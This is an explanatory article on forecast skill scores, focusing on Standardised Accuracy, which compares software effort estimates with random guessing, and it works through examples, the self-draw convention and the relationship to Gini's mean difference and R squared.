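# Skill scores that compare forecast error with random guessing

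## Forecast errors, baselines and skill scores

A skill score compares a forecaster's error with the error of a baseline, a simple rule that takes no expertise to apply, such as guessing or repeating yesterday's value. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the baseline scores 0, and one who does worse than the baseline scores below 0. Many authors give the score as a percentage.

Skill scores are most common in weather forecasting. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) notes that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the UK Met Office use them as headline measures, and that researchers have also applied them to economics, medicine, baseball and football. Software project estimation means forecasting how much work a project will take. *Evaluating Prediction Systems in Software Project Estimation* (Shepperd and MacDonell,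 2012) proposed a skill score for this task called Standardised Accuracy (SA), which uses random guessing as its baseline.

### Forecasts, outcomes and errors

A forecast here is a number that a person or a model gives for a quantity before its value is known. The outcome is the quantity's actual value, and the error is the difference between the two. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, subtract the forecast from the outcome. Other authors do the reverse, which only flips the sign. The absolute error is the error without its sign. In an example from the textbook chapter *Error measures*, customers demand 8 units of a product, so forecasts of 10 and 6 both have an absolute error of 2.

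The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the absolute errors over a set of forecasts:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\text{forecast}_i - \text{outcome}_i|$$

Software researchers often call the same quantity the mean absolute residual, or MAR. The ten temperature forecasts below, in degrees Celsius, come from *Forecast verification*, an online guide by meteorologists in the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research (JWGFVR).

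| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 5 | 10 | 9 | 15 | 22 | 13 | 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Outcome | −1 | 8 | 12 | 13 | 18 | 10 | 16 | 19 | 23 | 24 |
| Absolute error | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The absolute errors add up to 28, so the MAE is 2.8 °C. If the errors kept their signs, the average would be only 0.8 °C, because days colder than forecast would partly cancel days warmer than forecast. The MAE prevents this cancelling, but it also hides whether the forecasts tend to be too high or too low. Shepperd and MacDonell accept this limitation for single projects, but they point out that the direction of the errors might matter to someone who manages a portfolio of projects, where overruns and savings offset each other.

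### Two gaps in the raw error

An MAE has the same units as its data. Suppose one software company misses the length of its projects by 200 hours on average, and a team elsewhere misses by 3 story points, which are unitless numbers that a team gives to its tasks to express how much effort it expects. Nobody can tell from these two figures who forecasts better, because story points don't convert into hours at a fixed rate. Even two teams that both use story points may mean quite different amounts of work by the same number, since each team sets its own scale.

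The same problem arises when errors share a unit but the projects differ in size. If a researcher averages the errors on a 20,000-hour project and a 200-hour project, the large project will largely determine the result, however badly the forecaster did on the small one. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, warned that series with large numbers might dominate comparisons, and observed that few people in the early 1980s appreciated the need for measures without units. They cited a survey, published in 1982, that asked 145 forecasting experts which error measure they preferred for general statements about forecasting methods. The practitioners chose the root mean square error more often than any other measure. It gives more weight to large errors than the MAE does, and it also depends on units.

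The other gap is that no MAE except zero is good or bad in itself, even when everyone forecasts the same quantity in the same unit. An average miss of 2.8 °C is respectable where the temperature swings by ten degrees from one day to the next, but poor on a tropical island where every day is much like the last. Shepperd and MacDonell complain that researchers in their own field had no particular sense of what a "reasonable" error was, and so could not tell from the error alone whether a method was forecasting at all.

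### Accuracy and skill

Meteorologists distinguish accuracy from skill. JWGFVR defines accuracy as the level of agreement between forecast and truth, and skill as accuracy relative to a reference forecast, the meteorologists' term for a baseline. Forecasts may become more accurate merely because the weather has become easier to forecast. A measure of skill is meant to account for this, since easier weather makes the baseline more accurate too.

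A made-up year of rain forecasts from the same guide shows the difference. It rains on 105 of the 365 days, and the forecaster, who says only "rain" or "no rain", is right on 304 days, or 83% of the time. That is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who knows only that most days are dry could say "no rain" every day and be right on 260 days, or 71% of the time.

The general skill score puts such a comparison on a fixed scale:

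$$\text{skill score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{baseline score}}$$

The numerator is the forecaster's improvement over the baseline, and the denominator is the improvement a perfect forecaster would have made. In the rain example, the forecaster got 44 more days right than someone who always says "no rain". That person got 105 days wrong, so a perfect forecaster would have got 105 more days right. The skill score is therefore 44/105, or 0.42, which is much lower than the forecaster's accuracy of 83%.

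The formula works for any measure of accuracy that has a known best value. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology, which gives the same formula in its Australian Water Information Dictionary, adds that the perfect score is usually 0 or 1. It is 1 for a share of correct forecasts, as with the rain. It is 0 for an error, since a perfect forecaster makes none, and in that case the formula becomes simpler:

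$$\frac{\text{error} - \text{baseline error}}{0 - \text{baseline error}} = 1 - \frac{\text{error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

For the MAE, the skill score is 1 minus the forecast's MAE divided by the baseline's MAE. The division cancels the units, so a score based on hours can be compared with one based on story points, and the baseline supplies the point of comparison that the raw error lacked. If a simple baseline would have missed the company's projects by 500 hours on average, an MAE of 200 hours gives a skill score of 1 − 200/500, or 60%. If the same kind of baseline would have missed the other team's tasks by 4 story points on average, an MAE of 3 gives 25%. The company removed a larger share of its baseline's error, but it isn't necessarily the better forecaster, because one baseline may be much harder to beat than the other.

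Wheatcroft also reads the score as a share of the total possible gain, but objects to the word "possible" because the total assumes that someone could know the outcome exactly. Nobody can do that for a chaotic system like the atmosphere with imperfect measurements of its present state, so a forecaster who makes the best use of the available information may still score well below 1.

The score also has a maximum of 1 but no minimum, because an error can be any number of times larger than the baseline's. Half the baseline's error gives a score of 0.5, twice the error gives −1, and ten times the error gives −9. This causes problems when researchers average scores over many tasks. A model that halves the error on one task and doubles it on another has an average score of −0.25, although the two results arguably cancel. To avoid this, Shchur and colleagues (2025) average the error ratios first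 in *fev-bench*, a test of AI forecasting models on 100 tasks. They use the geometric mean, under which ratios of ½ and 2 average to 1, and then subtract the result from 1. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (2026) uses the same procedure, which for a single task is the formula above times 100.

Negative scores occur in practice. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models and simple statistical methods forecast quantities from simulated data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. Its baseline repeats the last known value. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 72.5%, so it removed nearly three quarters of the baseline's error. On the tasks where future conditions lay outside anything in the history, linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to past data, scored −6.7%, meaning its error was slightly larger than the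 baseline's.

### Common baselines

Four baselines recur in this literature. Random guessing forecasts each case with the actual value of another case, drawn at random from the same data. A constant forecast is the same number for every case, usually the mean or median of the known cases. Persistence assumes that the latest observation will continue, for example that tomorrow's temperature will equal today's. It is the baseline in *WhatIf-Bench*, and outside meteorology it is usually called the naive or random-walk forecast. Climatology is the long-run average weather at a place. Meteorologists usually use either climatology or persistence as the baseline, according to *Climatology, persistence, and their linear combination as standards of reference in skill scores* (Murphy, 1992).

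The choice of baseline has a large effect on the skill score. The ten temperature forecasts above have an MAE of 2.8 °C regardless of the baseline, but their skill varies with it. The climatological value used here is 14 °C, which JWGFVR assumes for the example.

| Baseline | MAE of the baseline | Skill score of the ten forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing among the other nine outcomes | 8.8 °C | 68% |
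| Constant forecast (14.2 °C, the mean of the ten outcomes) | 5.8 °C | 52% |
| Climatology (14 °C) | 5.8 °C | 52% |
| Persistence (days 2 to 10 only) | 4.6 °C | 46% |

Persistence cannot forecast day 1 because it has no earlier temperature to use, so the last row compares it with the forecaster's error on the remaining nine days, which is 2.4 °C. The temperatures in this example drift upwards, so yesterday's value predicts today's better than the average does. Random guessing uses neither the drift nor the average, so it is the easiest of the four baselines to beat. A skill score is therefore hard to interpret unless its author names the baseline.

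### Why software estimation needed a new measure

By 2012 researchers had worked on forecasting the cost and effort of software projects for about forty years, and a 2007 survey had found more than 300 journal papers on the subject. Shepperd and MacDonell worried that this work had not produced consistent findings. They cite a review of 15 studies that compared expert judgement with formal models: five favoured the experts, five favoured the models and five found no difference. Another review covered 20 studies that compared regression with estimation by analogy, a method that looks up similar past projects and uses their actual effort. Seven favoured regression, nine favoured analogy and four favoured neither. These results gave little guidance on which method a software company should use.

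Some of the disagreement may be genuine, since methods can suit some data and not others. But Shepperd and MacDonell put part of the blame on the way researchers measured accuracy. The popular measure was the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE), which divides each absolute error by the actual value and then takes the average:

$$\text{MMRE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\text{actual}_i - \text{estimate}_i|}{\text{actual}_i}$$

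The MMRE is attractive because it has no units and seems to need no baseline. A miss of 20 hours on a 100-hour project and a miss of 2 story points on a 10-point task are both 20% errors.

The flaw is that it penalizes overestimates more than underestimates. Shepperd and MacDonell show this with two projects. The first has an actual value of 10 and an estimate of 100, for a relative error of 90/10, or 900%. The second has an actual value of 100 and an estimate of 10, for a relative error of 90/100, or 90%. Both estimates miss by 90, but the first has ten times the relative error because the miss is divided by a smaller actual value. Since no estimate can fall below zero, an underestimate can never have a relative error above 100%, while an overestimate has no upper limit.

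This flaw can also change which method ranks best. For the same two projects, with actual values of 10 and 100, a forecaster who always answers 10 has relative errors of zero and 90%, for an MMRE of 45%. A forecaster who always answers 100 has relative errors of 900% and zero, for an MMRE of 450%. Both have an MAE of 45. Researchers who rank methods by MMRE will therefore tend to prefer those that estimate low, and Shepperd and MacDonell note the irony that real software estimates are already too optimistic. The flaw was already known in 2012, since Kitchenham and colleagues had pointed it out in 2001, but researchers had kept using the measure.

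Going back to the plain MAE would remove the asymmetry, because the MAE does not divide by the actual value. But it would also bring back the two gaps, and the field needs comparisons across data sets because its evidence comes from many small ones, each with its own typical project size. Shepperd and MacDonell kept the MAE and turned it into a skill score by dividing a method's MAE by the MAE of random guessing on the same projects and subtracting the result from 1.

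## How Standardised Accuracy is calculated and read

Random guessing has no single MAE, because its error depends on which values the guesser happens to draw. Shepperd and MacDonell deal with this by guessing many times and averaging the results. For a set of *n* finished projects, their procedure has four steps:

1. For each project, draw one of the other *n* − 1 projects at random, all with equal probability, and take its actual effort as the guess.
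2. Compute the MAE of the *n* guesses. This completes one run.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times, typically 1,000, and average the MAEs of the runs.
4. Divide the model's MAE by this average, subtract the result from 1, and multiply by 100 to get a percentage.

$$\text{SA} = \left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{model}}}{\overline{\text{MAE}}_{\text{guessing}}}\right) \times 100$$

The bar marks the average over the runs. The guesses are the actual efforts of other projects in the same data, so nobody can compute SA until all the projects are complete. A company could not use random guessing of this kind to plan its next project.

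### A worked example

Suppose five projects took 10, 20, 30, 60 and 180 days, and a model had forecast 15, 15, 40, 50 and 120 days. The table shows the model's errors and two possible runs of random guessing, all in days.

| | Project A | Project B | Project C | Project D | Project E | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effort | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 180 | |
| Model's forecast | 15 | 15 | 40 | 50 | 120 | |
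| Model's absolute error | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 60 | 18 |
| Guess in run 1 | 60 | 10 | 180 | 30 | 20 | |
| Absolute error in run 1 | 50 | 10 | 150 | 30 | 160 | 80 |
| Guess in run 2 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 60 | |
| Absolute error in run 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 120 | 38 |

In run 2, project B supplied the guess for three other projects. The procedure allows this because the draws for different projects are independent. *A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation* (Whigham and colleagues, 2015) describes the sampling as "with replacement", which is right in the sense that several projects can draw the same one. It would be wrong if it meant that a project can draw itself, which is not allowed under the 2012 rule.

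The average over many runs has an exact value, and for five projects it takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Every project is equally likely to draw each of the others, so in the long run every pair of projects turns up equally often. The average error of guessing is therefore the average gap between two different projects. The five projects form ten pairs. Project A differs from the other four by 10, 20, 50 and 170 days, project B from the remaining three by 10, 40 and 160, project C from D and E by 30 and 150, and D from E by 120. These gaps add up to 760 days, so guessing has an MAE of 76 days, and the model's score is

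$$\text{SA} = \left(1 - \frac{18}{76}\right) \times 100 \approx 76\%$$

The number 76 appears twice by coincidence. The brackets matter because without them only the fraction is multiplied by 100, which would give this model a score of about −23. One copy of the 2012 paper leaves them out.

In this example, the MAE of a single run has a standard deviation of about 23 days, so the average of 1,000 simulated runs will usually fall within a day and a half of the exact value, 76 days. A difference of that size changes the SA by less than half a percentage point. The simulation must average the errors rather than the guesses, because averaging the guesses first produces something close to a constant forecast, which is a stronger baseline.

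### The 5% quantile

The runs also show that a respectable score may be due to luck when there are few projects. The guesses in run 2 have an MAE of 38 days, half the long-run average, so a model that produced them would have an SA of 50%.

Shepperd and MacDonell guard against this by sorting the MAEs of the runs from lowest to highest and finding the 5% quantile, the value that cuts off the lowest 5%. With 1,000 runs, it lies at about the 50th lowest MAE. If a model's MAE is below this threshold, guessing would rarely have done as well. They compare the threshold to the 5% significance level of an ordinary statistical test, with the advantage that it requires no assumptions about the population the projects came from. They simulate guesses because an average alone would not show how much the runs vary.

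The five projects are few enough to check every possible run. Each project has four possible guesses, so there are 4⁵ = 1,024 equally likely combinations. In 50 of them, or 4.9%, the MAE is 44 days or less. The next possible value is 46 days, and including it would raise the share to 7.7%. The threshold is therefore about 44 days, which corresponds to an SA of 42%. The model's MAE of 18 days is far below this threshold, and random guessing could not have matched it, because the lowest MAE among the 1,024 combinations is 36 days. With 16 projects there would be 15¹⁶ combinations, more than six billion billion, so researchers have to sample them.

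The 2012 paper gives thresholds for three sets of real projects, which researchers call Atkinson, Telecom1 and Desharnais:

| Data set | Projects | 5% quantile of guessing (MAE) | SA at that threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5 | 44 | 42% |
| Atkinson | 16 | 210.8 | 26% |
| Telecom1 | 18 | 201.2 | 25% |
| Desharnais | 77 | 3,556 | 14% |

The SA a model needs to show that it does better than random guessing falls as the number of projects grows, because lucky and unlucky guesses cancel out better over many projects. An SA of 20% would be fair evidence of real forecasting on the 77 Desharnais projects, but random guessing could too easily reach it on the 16 Atkinson projects. Readers therefore can't judge whether an SA is good evidence if a paper doesn't report the number of projects.

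The 5% is the share of guessing runs that do at least as well as the threshold. It is not the probability that a particular result came from luck, so Shepperd and MacDonell slightly overstate the case when they write that a result beyond the threshold has a less than one in twenty chance of being a random occurrence. A researcher who tries twenty methods that are no better than guessing should expect one of them to pass. A method that uses no information about individual projects can also pass easily. In the worked example, a constant forecast of 30 days has an MAE of 42 and would pass.

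### Whether a project may draw itself

Langdon, Dolado and colleagues (2016), in *Exact Mean Absolute Error of Baseline Predictor, MARP0*, object to the rule that the guess for a project must be drawn from the other projects. They argue that the rule wrongly excludes some correct guesses, which makes the error of guessing slightly too large and SA slightly too high. They also point out that, for commonly used data sets, the error of guessing is practical to calculate exactly, without simulation.

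If a project's own actual value can also be drawn as its guess, each of the five projects has five possible guesses instead of four, so there are 25 combinations of a project and a guess. Five of these have no error because the guess is the project's own value. The other 20 are the ten pairs of projects counted twice, since A's value can be the guess for B and B's value the guess for A, and their errors add up to 2 × 760 = 1,520 days. The MAE of guessing is then 1,520/25 = 60.8 days, and the model's SA falls from 76% to 70%.

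For *n* projects with actual efforts *y*, the two conventions give

$$\text{without self-draws: } \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|y_i-y_j| \qquad \text{with self-draws: } \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{i<j}|y_i-y_j|$$

where the sum covers each pair once. Both formulas are exact, so a researcher can give up simulation for the average without accepting the objection about self-draws. (The 5% quantile still needs the runs.) The calculation is cheap. Xia, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Why Software Effort Estimation Needs SBSE*, tested estimation methods on nine widely used data sets with between 15 and 499 projects. Even the largest has only 124,251 pairs, which an ordinary computer can add up in a moment.

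The two formulas differ by a factor of (*n* − 1)/*n*. A guesser who may draw any project has a 1/*n* chance of drawing the one being estimated, which gives no error, so self-draws reduce the average error by a fraction 1/*n*. That is 20% for five projects, 7% for 15 and 0.2% for 499. Allowing self-draws lowers SA by (100 − SA)/(*n* − 1) percentage points, where SA is the score without self-draws, so the effect is smaller for better models. A model with an SA of 50% would lose 3.6 points on the set of 15 projects and 0.1 points on the set of 499.

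One argument for excluding self-draws is that a forecaster does not know a project's actual effort, whereas a guesser who can draw it is sometimes given the answer. Including self-draws also introduces a statistical bias. If the projects are a random sample from a larger population, the average gap in effort between different projects in the sample is an unbiased estimate of the average gap between two projects in that population. Counting each project's zero gap with itself makes this estimate too small.

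Langdon and colleagues also call their version unbiased, and it is, but for a different quantity. It gives the average error of someone who has the complete list of outcomes and assigns them at random, one to each project. Each project has a 1/*n* probability of getting its own value back, so this average includes self-draws. Shepperd and MacDonell themselves describe random guessing as "a form of permutation", meaning a reshuffling of the outcomes, and an ordinary reshuffle can leave some values in place.

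Excluding self-draws seems the better choice for a score meant to grade forecasts, since no forecaster starts with the list of outcomes. It also remains in use. *Agile Effort Estimation* (Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro, 2022), which retests a deep-learning method for forecasting story points, defines guessing as a draw from the remaining *n* − 1 cases, although Sarro co-wrote the 2016 objection. The choice hardly matters for large data sets, but with small ones authors need to say which convention they used, because mixing them can reverse a ranking. In the worked example, a model with an MAE of 18 days scores 70% with self-draws, while a worse model with an MAE of 20 days scores 74% without them.

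### Range and sign

Like any skill score, SA is 100% for perfect forecasts, 0 for forecasts as accurate as the baseline, and negative for worse ones, with no lower limit. *Are Comprehensive Quality Models Necessary for Evaluating Software Quality?* (2017), which applies SA to software quality instead of effort, takes a score close to 100% to indicate an almost perfect model. Xia and colleagues call a model with a score near zero "practically useless".

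Scores in between are easy to misread, partly because of the word "accuracy". The score in the worked example means only that the model's average error was 76% smaller than that of random guessing. It does not mean that the model was right 76% of the time, as none of its five forecasts was exactly right. Nor does it mean that the forecasts came within 24% of the actual efforts on average, since their relative errors range from 17% to 50%.

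A mistake in units can push the score far below zero. Suppose the model in the example had produced its forecasts in hours, at eight hours to the day, and someone entered them in the table as days. The forecasts would be 120, 120, 320, 400 and 960 days, with an MAE of 324 days and an SA of −326%. Xia and colleagues charted both relative errors and SA on a scale from 0 to 100%, and the results for one regression method often fell outside it. Results outside that scale are either relative errors above 100% or SA values below zero.

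Shepperd and MacDonell describe a negative value as "worrisome", and argue that a model which cannot beat guessing makes no meaningful use of the information about each project. A negative SA usually justifies that suspicion but doesn't prove it. The forecasts in the wrong unit, for example, contain the same information as the original ones, and dividing them by eight would restore the score of 76%. A model that consistently forecasts far too high or too low may need only a correction of scale. A slightly negative score on a small data set may also be due to chance, as about half of all guessing runs do worse than the typical run.

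SA is a ratio, like the MMRE, but it does not share the MMRE's bias towards low estimates. SA divides the average error by one number for the whole data set, whereas the MMRE divides each error by the effort of its own project. A miss of 90 days therefore counts the same in SA whichever project it occurs on and whether the estimate is too high or too low. Shepperd and MacDonell defend SA less directly, arguing that the ratio is harmless here because only one direction, better than random, is of interest.

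### Changing the units

If the five projects were measured in hours, at eight hours to the day, every actual effort, forecast and guess would be eight times as large. The model's MAE would be 144 hours and the MAE of guessing would be 608 hours, but SA would still be 76% because the factor of eight cancels in their ratio. Likewise, a team that doubled all its story points would double its MAE and leave its SA unchanged.

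This makes SA useful to literature reviewers, who have to compare studies of very different projects. *Predicting Software Effort from Use Case Points* (2020) gathers studies that forecast effort from use case points, a measure of how much a program has to do for its users. The MAEs in these studies average 2,093, but that figure depends heavily on which projects each study included. One study reports an MAE of 33.7 and another 1,761.4, and these numbers alone don't show which method forecast better. The average SA of 72.7% is easier to interpret. It means that, in the studies that reported SA, the methods' error was on average nearly three quarters lower than that of random guessing.

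Data sets can still differ in difficulty after the units are removed. SA depends on the spread of the actual efforts as well as on the forecasts. Leaving the 180-day project out of the worked example removes the model's worst forecast and lowers its MAE from 18 to 7.5 days. But its SA also falls, from 76% to 72%, because guessing among the four remaining projects has an MAE of only 27 days. A few unusually large projects can therefore account for part of a high SA, because they increase the error of guessing.

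### When the raw MAE is the better report

When researchers compare models on the same projects, SA ranks them in the same order as MAE. The error of guessing is the same for every model, so the model with the lowest MAE has the highest SA. In the worked example, each extra day of MAE lowers SA by 1.3 percentage points. A second model with an MAE of 24 days would score 68% and rank second on both measures. On a single test set, SA adds only a zero point that shows whether the models are better than guessing.

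Tawosi and colleagues compare models separately within each project. They discuss all their results in terms of MAE and report the SA values in an online appendix. The main text still shows which model forecast best, but readers need the appendix to see how much better it did than random guessing.

MAE and SA can rank models differently when they are averaged over several data sets. Suppose that a model has an MAE of 200 hours on one set of projects, where guessing would have 400, and an MAE of 3 story points on another, where guessing would have 4. A rival has MAEs of 220 hours and 1 story point on the same sets. The first model's SA scores are 50% and 25%, an average of 37.5%, while the rival's are 45% and 75%, an average of 60%. The first model has the lower average MAE, at 101.5 against 110.5. SA gives the more sensible ranking here, because the average MAE adds hours to story points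 and is dominated by the hours.

The raw MAE is more useful to report when the cost of an error depends on its size in hours or days. Weisstein, in the MathWorld entry *Mean Absolute Error*, notes that the MAE weights errors linearly, so a miss of 20 hours counts twice as much as a miss of 10. If each hour missed costs a company €60, an MAE of 200 hours means an average cost of €12,000 per project, which cannot be calculated from an SA of 50% alone.

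SA can mislead a manager. Suppose one department has an MAE of 200 hours where guessing would have 400, and another has an MAE of 2,000 hours where guessing would have 10,000. The second department has the better score, 80% against 50%, but it misses by ten times as many hours per project. If the company can afford to improve the estimates of only one department, the money would probably do more good in the second. Neither measure suits a company for which large overruns do disproportionately more harm than small ones, because both SA and the MAE weight errors in proportion to their size.

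A paper can usually report both MAE and SA in one table, and readers can then use them to work out the error of random guessing. The study of use case points reports an MAE of 1,761.4 and an SA of 73.15%. Dividing 1,761.4 by 1 − 0.7315 gives about 6,560, the mean absolute error of random guessing on the same projects.

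## What random guessing is worth as a baseline

The average gap between two different cases, which is the exact MAE of random guessing, is also a common measure of spread. Statisticians call it Gini's mean difference, after Corrado Gini, who is better known for an index of income inequality. Capaldo and Navarro (2024), in *New multivariate Gini's indices*, define it as the expected absolute difference between a random quantity and an independent copy of itself:

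$$G = E|X - X'|$$

*E* stands for the expected value, or long-run average. In random guessing, *X* is a project's actual effort and *X′* is the guess. *When Is the Gini Loading More Prudent?* (Mohammed, 2026) gives an example from insurance, where *G* is the expected difference between the claims of two customers with the same risk profile.

*On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference* (Gerstenberger and Vogel, 2014) averages the gaps over all pairs of different cases in a finite set, which matches the 2012 rule that a project may not draw itself. *Bellwethers* (2017) divides by *n*² instead, which allows a project to draw itself. Either way, the SA baseline depends only on how much the actual efforts differ from each other.

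### Guessing is worse than forecasting the mean

Shepperd and MacDonell write that, over many runs, the MAE of guessing will "converge on simply using the sample mean". This is a mistake. The guesses for a project do average out to the mean of the other projects, but the errors of the guesses do not average out to the error of that mean. The five projects from the worked example show the difference (all figures in days):

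| | Project A | Project B | Project C | Project D | Project E | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effort | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 180 | |
| Average error of guessing | 62.5 | 55 | 52.5 | 60 | 150 | 76 |
| Mean of the other four projects | 72.5 | 70 | 67.5 | 60 | 30 | |
| Error of that mean | 62.5 | 50 | 37.5 | 0 | 150 | 60 |

Project D shows this most clearly. The possible guesses are 10, 20, 30 and 180 days, which miss by 50, 40, 30 and 120 days, or 60 on average. But the mean of the four guesses is 60 days, which is the correct answer, so someone who forecasts the mean makes no error. The low guesses offset the high one when a forecaster averages the guesses first, but not when each guess's error is counted separately.

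The general rule follows from Jensen's inequality. For any convex function, meaning one whose graph never bends downwards, the function of an average is at most the average of the function. The absolute error of a guess is convex, since its graph is a V with its lowest point at the outcome *y*. Therefore

$$|y - E(X')| \le E|y - X'|$$

The left side is the error of forecasting the mean, and the right side is the average error of guessing. Because the inequality holds for each project separately, the mean of the other projects never has a larger MAE than guessing. The two sides are equal when every possible guess lies on the same side of the outcome, as for projects A and E, the shortest and the longest. If the data contain at least three different values, some project has guesses on both sides of its outcome, so the mean has a strictly smaller MAE than guessing.

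In the example, forecasting each project as the mean of the other four gives an SA of 1 − 60/76, or 21%. Using the median instead gives forecasts of 45, 45, 40, 25 and 25 days, with an MAE of 52 days and an SA of 32%. A forecaster who knows some other projects can therefore score above zero without knowing anything about the project being forecast. Measured against the median rather than random guessing, the model with an SA of 76% has a skill score of 1 − 18/52, or 65%.

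### The median forecast scores between 0 and 50%

The median's advantage over guessing has limits that hold for every distribution. A forecaster who always forecasts the median *m* has an MAE of *D* = *E*|*X* − *m*| and an SA of 1 − *D*/*G*.

The lower limit follows from the fact, mentioned by Gerstenberger and Vogel, that the median minimizes the average absolute deviation. Any other fixed forecast therefore has an expected error of at least *D*. This is true of each forecast a random guesser makes, so it is also true of their average. Hence *G* ≥ *D*, and SA is at least zero.

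The upper limit comes from the triangle inequality. The distance between two numbers is never greater than the distance from the first to *m* plus the distance from *m* to the second:

$$|X - X'| \le |X - m| + |m - X'|$$

Both terms on the right have the expected value *D*, so *G* ≤ 2*D*. The ratio *D*/*G* is therefore at least one half, so SA is at most 50%.

Two simple cases come close to the limits. If half of a team's tasks take one day and half take three, the median forecast misses by one day on average. A guesser is right half the time and misses by two days the other half, so guessing also misses by one day on average and the median scores 0. If nine tasks in ten take one day and the tenth takes 11 days, the median forecast of one day still misses by one day on average, but guessing misses by 1.8 days, so the median scores 44%. As the long tasks become rarer, the score approaches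 50% without reaching it.

For common distributions, the score lies in between. The table is based on Gerstenberger and Vogel's formulas for the uniform, normal and Laplace distributions, Mohammed's result that the guessing error of an exponential distribution equals its mean, and standard formulas for the rest.

| Distribution of outcomes | MAE of guessing | MAE of the median | SA of the median | SA of the mean |
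|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (evenly spread from 0 to 1) | 0.333 | 0.250 | 25% | 25% |
| Normal (standard deviation 1) | 1.128 | 0.798 | 29% | 29% |
| Exponential (mean 1) | 1.000 | 0.693 | 31% | 26% |
| Laplace (scale 1) | 1.500 | 1.000 | 33% | 33% |
| Lognormal (median 1, sigma 1) | 1.716 | 1.126 | 34% | 26% |

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the outcome is normally distributed, and sigma is the standard deviation of that logarithm. With a sigma of 1, about two thirds of the cases lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median. With a sigma of 2, the cases differ far more, and forecasting the median for every case scores 43%.

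The lognormal row is probably the most relevant to software. Jørgensen considers this distribution typical of software effort in *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, because effort cannot fall below zero and has a long tail of large overruns. On such data, a forecaster can get about a third of the way to a perfect score by giving the median every time. If the efforts of the Atkinson, Telecom1 and Desharnais projects are roughly lognormal, the median should also pass the 5% significance test on all three, since none of the thresholds is above 26%.

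The proof of the upper limit works for any constant, not only the median. On a large data set, an SA well above 50% therefore cannot come from a constant forecast, so the model must be distinguishing between some projects. Small data sets need a correction because the rule against self-draws makes guessing slightly worse. The limit for *n* projects is 50 + 50/*n* percent, which is 60% for five projects and 50.6% for 77. The model in the worked example scores 76%, which is above the limit for its five projects.

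The lower limit is less reliable in practice because it assumes that the forecaster knows the true median. Suppose four tasks take 1, 1, 3 and 3 days, and a forecaster predicts each task's length as the median of the other three. For a one-day task, the others take 1, 3 and 3 days, so the forecast is 3. For a three-day task, the others take 1, 1 and 3 days, so the forecast is 1. Every forecast is off by two days, while random guesses are off by 1.33 days on average, so the SA is −50%.

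### Squared errors and R squared

For squared errors, always forecasting the mean has a skill score of exactly 50% against random guessing, whatever the distribution. Mohammed writes the variance as half of the expected squared gap between two independent draws, so the mean squared error of guessing is twice the variance. Forecasting the mean reduces this error to the variance, because the outcome still varies but the forecast no longer does.

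This gives a simple link to R squared, a common measure of how well a statistical model fits. In the form that researchers use for judging forecasts, it is 1 minus the model's mean squared error (MSE) divided by the variance. R squared is thus itself a skill score, with the mean of the outcomes as its baseline. Hydrologists use the same formula to compare simulated with observed river flows, and call it the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. The skill score against guessing is

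$$1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{2 \times \text{variance}} = 1 - \frac{1 - R^2}{2} = \frac{1 + R^2}{2}$$

A model with an R squared of zero, which is no better than the mean, scores 50% against guessing. A model has to be much worse than the mean, with an R squared of −1, before it scores zero. In the worked example the model's R squared is 80%, and its skill against guessing is 90%. (These figures allow self-draws. Without them the second figure would be 92%.)

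Absolute errors have no such conversion, because the ratio between the error of forecasting the mean and the error of guessing depends on the shape of the distribution. If a paper reports only SA, readers therefore can't work out how the model compares with a constant forecast unless they have the actual efforts.

### The same error in different data

SA has no units, but it still depends on how varied the data are. Suppose two teams both have an MAE of 3 story points, and a point means the same amount of work for both. The first team's tasks are spread evenly over a range of 12 points, so random guessing is off by 4 points on average and the team's SA is 25%. The second team's tasks are spread evenly over a range of 36 points, so random guessing is off by 12 points on average and the team's SA is 75%.

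This difference is at least partly real, because the second team's estimates contain more information about its tasks. The first team could have had the same MAE by giving the middle value for every task, whereas the second team would have missed by 9 points on average if it had done that. But a manager who needs to know how far off the next estimate will be should expect an error of 3 points from either team.

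The dependence on spread can also hide an improvement. Suppose a team with a range of 12 points has an MAE of 2 and an SA of 50%. It then splits its larger tasks, which reduces the range to 6 points, and its MAE falls to 1.2. Random guessing is now off by only 2 points on average, so the SA falls to 40% even though the estimates have become more accurate.

Mixing very different kinds of task has the opposite effect. For example, half of the tasks in a data set might be bug fixes, evenly spread between 0 and 12 hours, and half new features, evenly spread between 100 and 112 hours. A forecaster who says 6 hours for every fix and 106 hours for every feature misses by 3 hours on average. Half of the random guesses come from the same kind of task and miss by 4 hours on average, while the other half miss by an average of 100, for an MAE of 52 hours. The forecaster's SA is therefore 94%, which requires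 only telling a fix from a feature. Within either group, the same forecasts score only 25%. A high SA on a mixed data set is thus weak evidence that a model can tell similar projects apart, which is usually harder and more useful.

The random-guessing baseline depends on the differences between outcomes, not their size. According to Capaldo and Navarro, adding the same amount to every outcome leaves Gini's mean difference unchanged. If every project in the worked example had taken 1,000 days longer and the model had forecast 1,000 days more, the SA would still be 76%, but the model's relative errors would have fallen to a few percent at most, which many managers would consider a large improvement.

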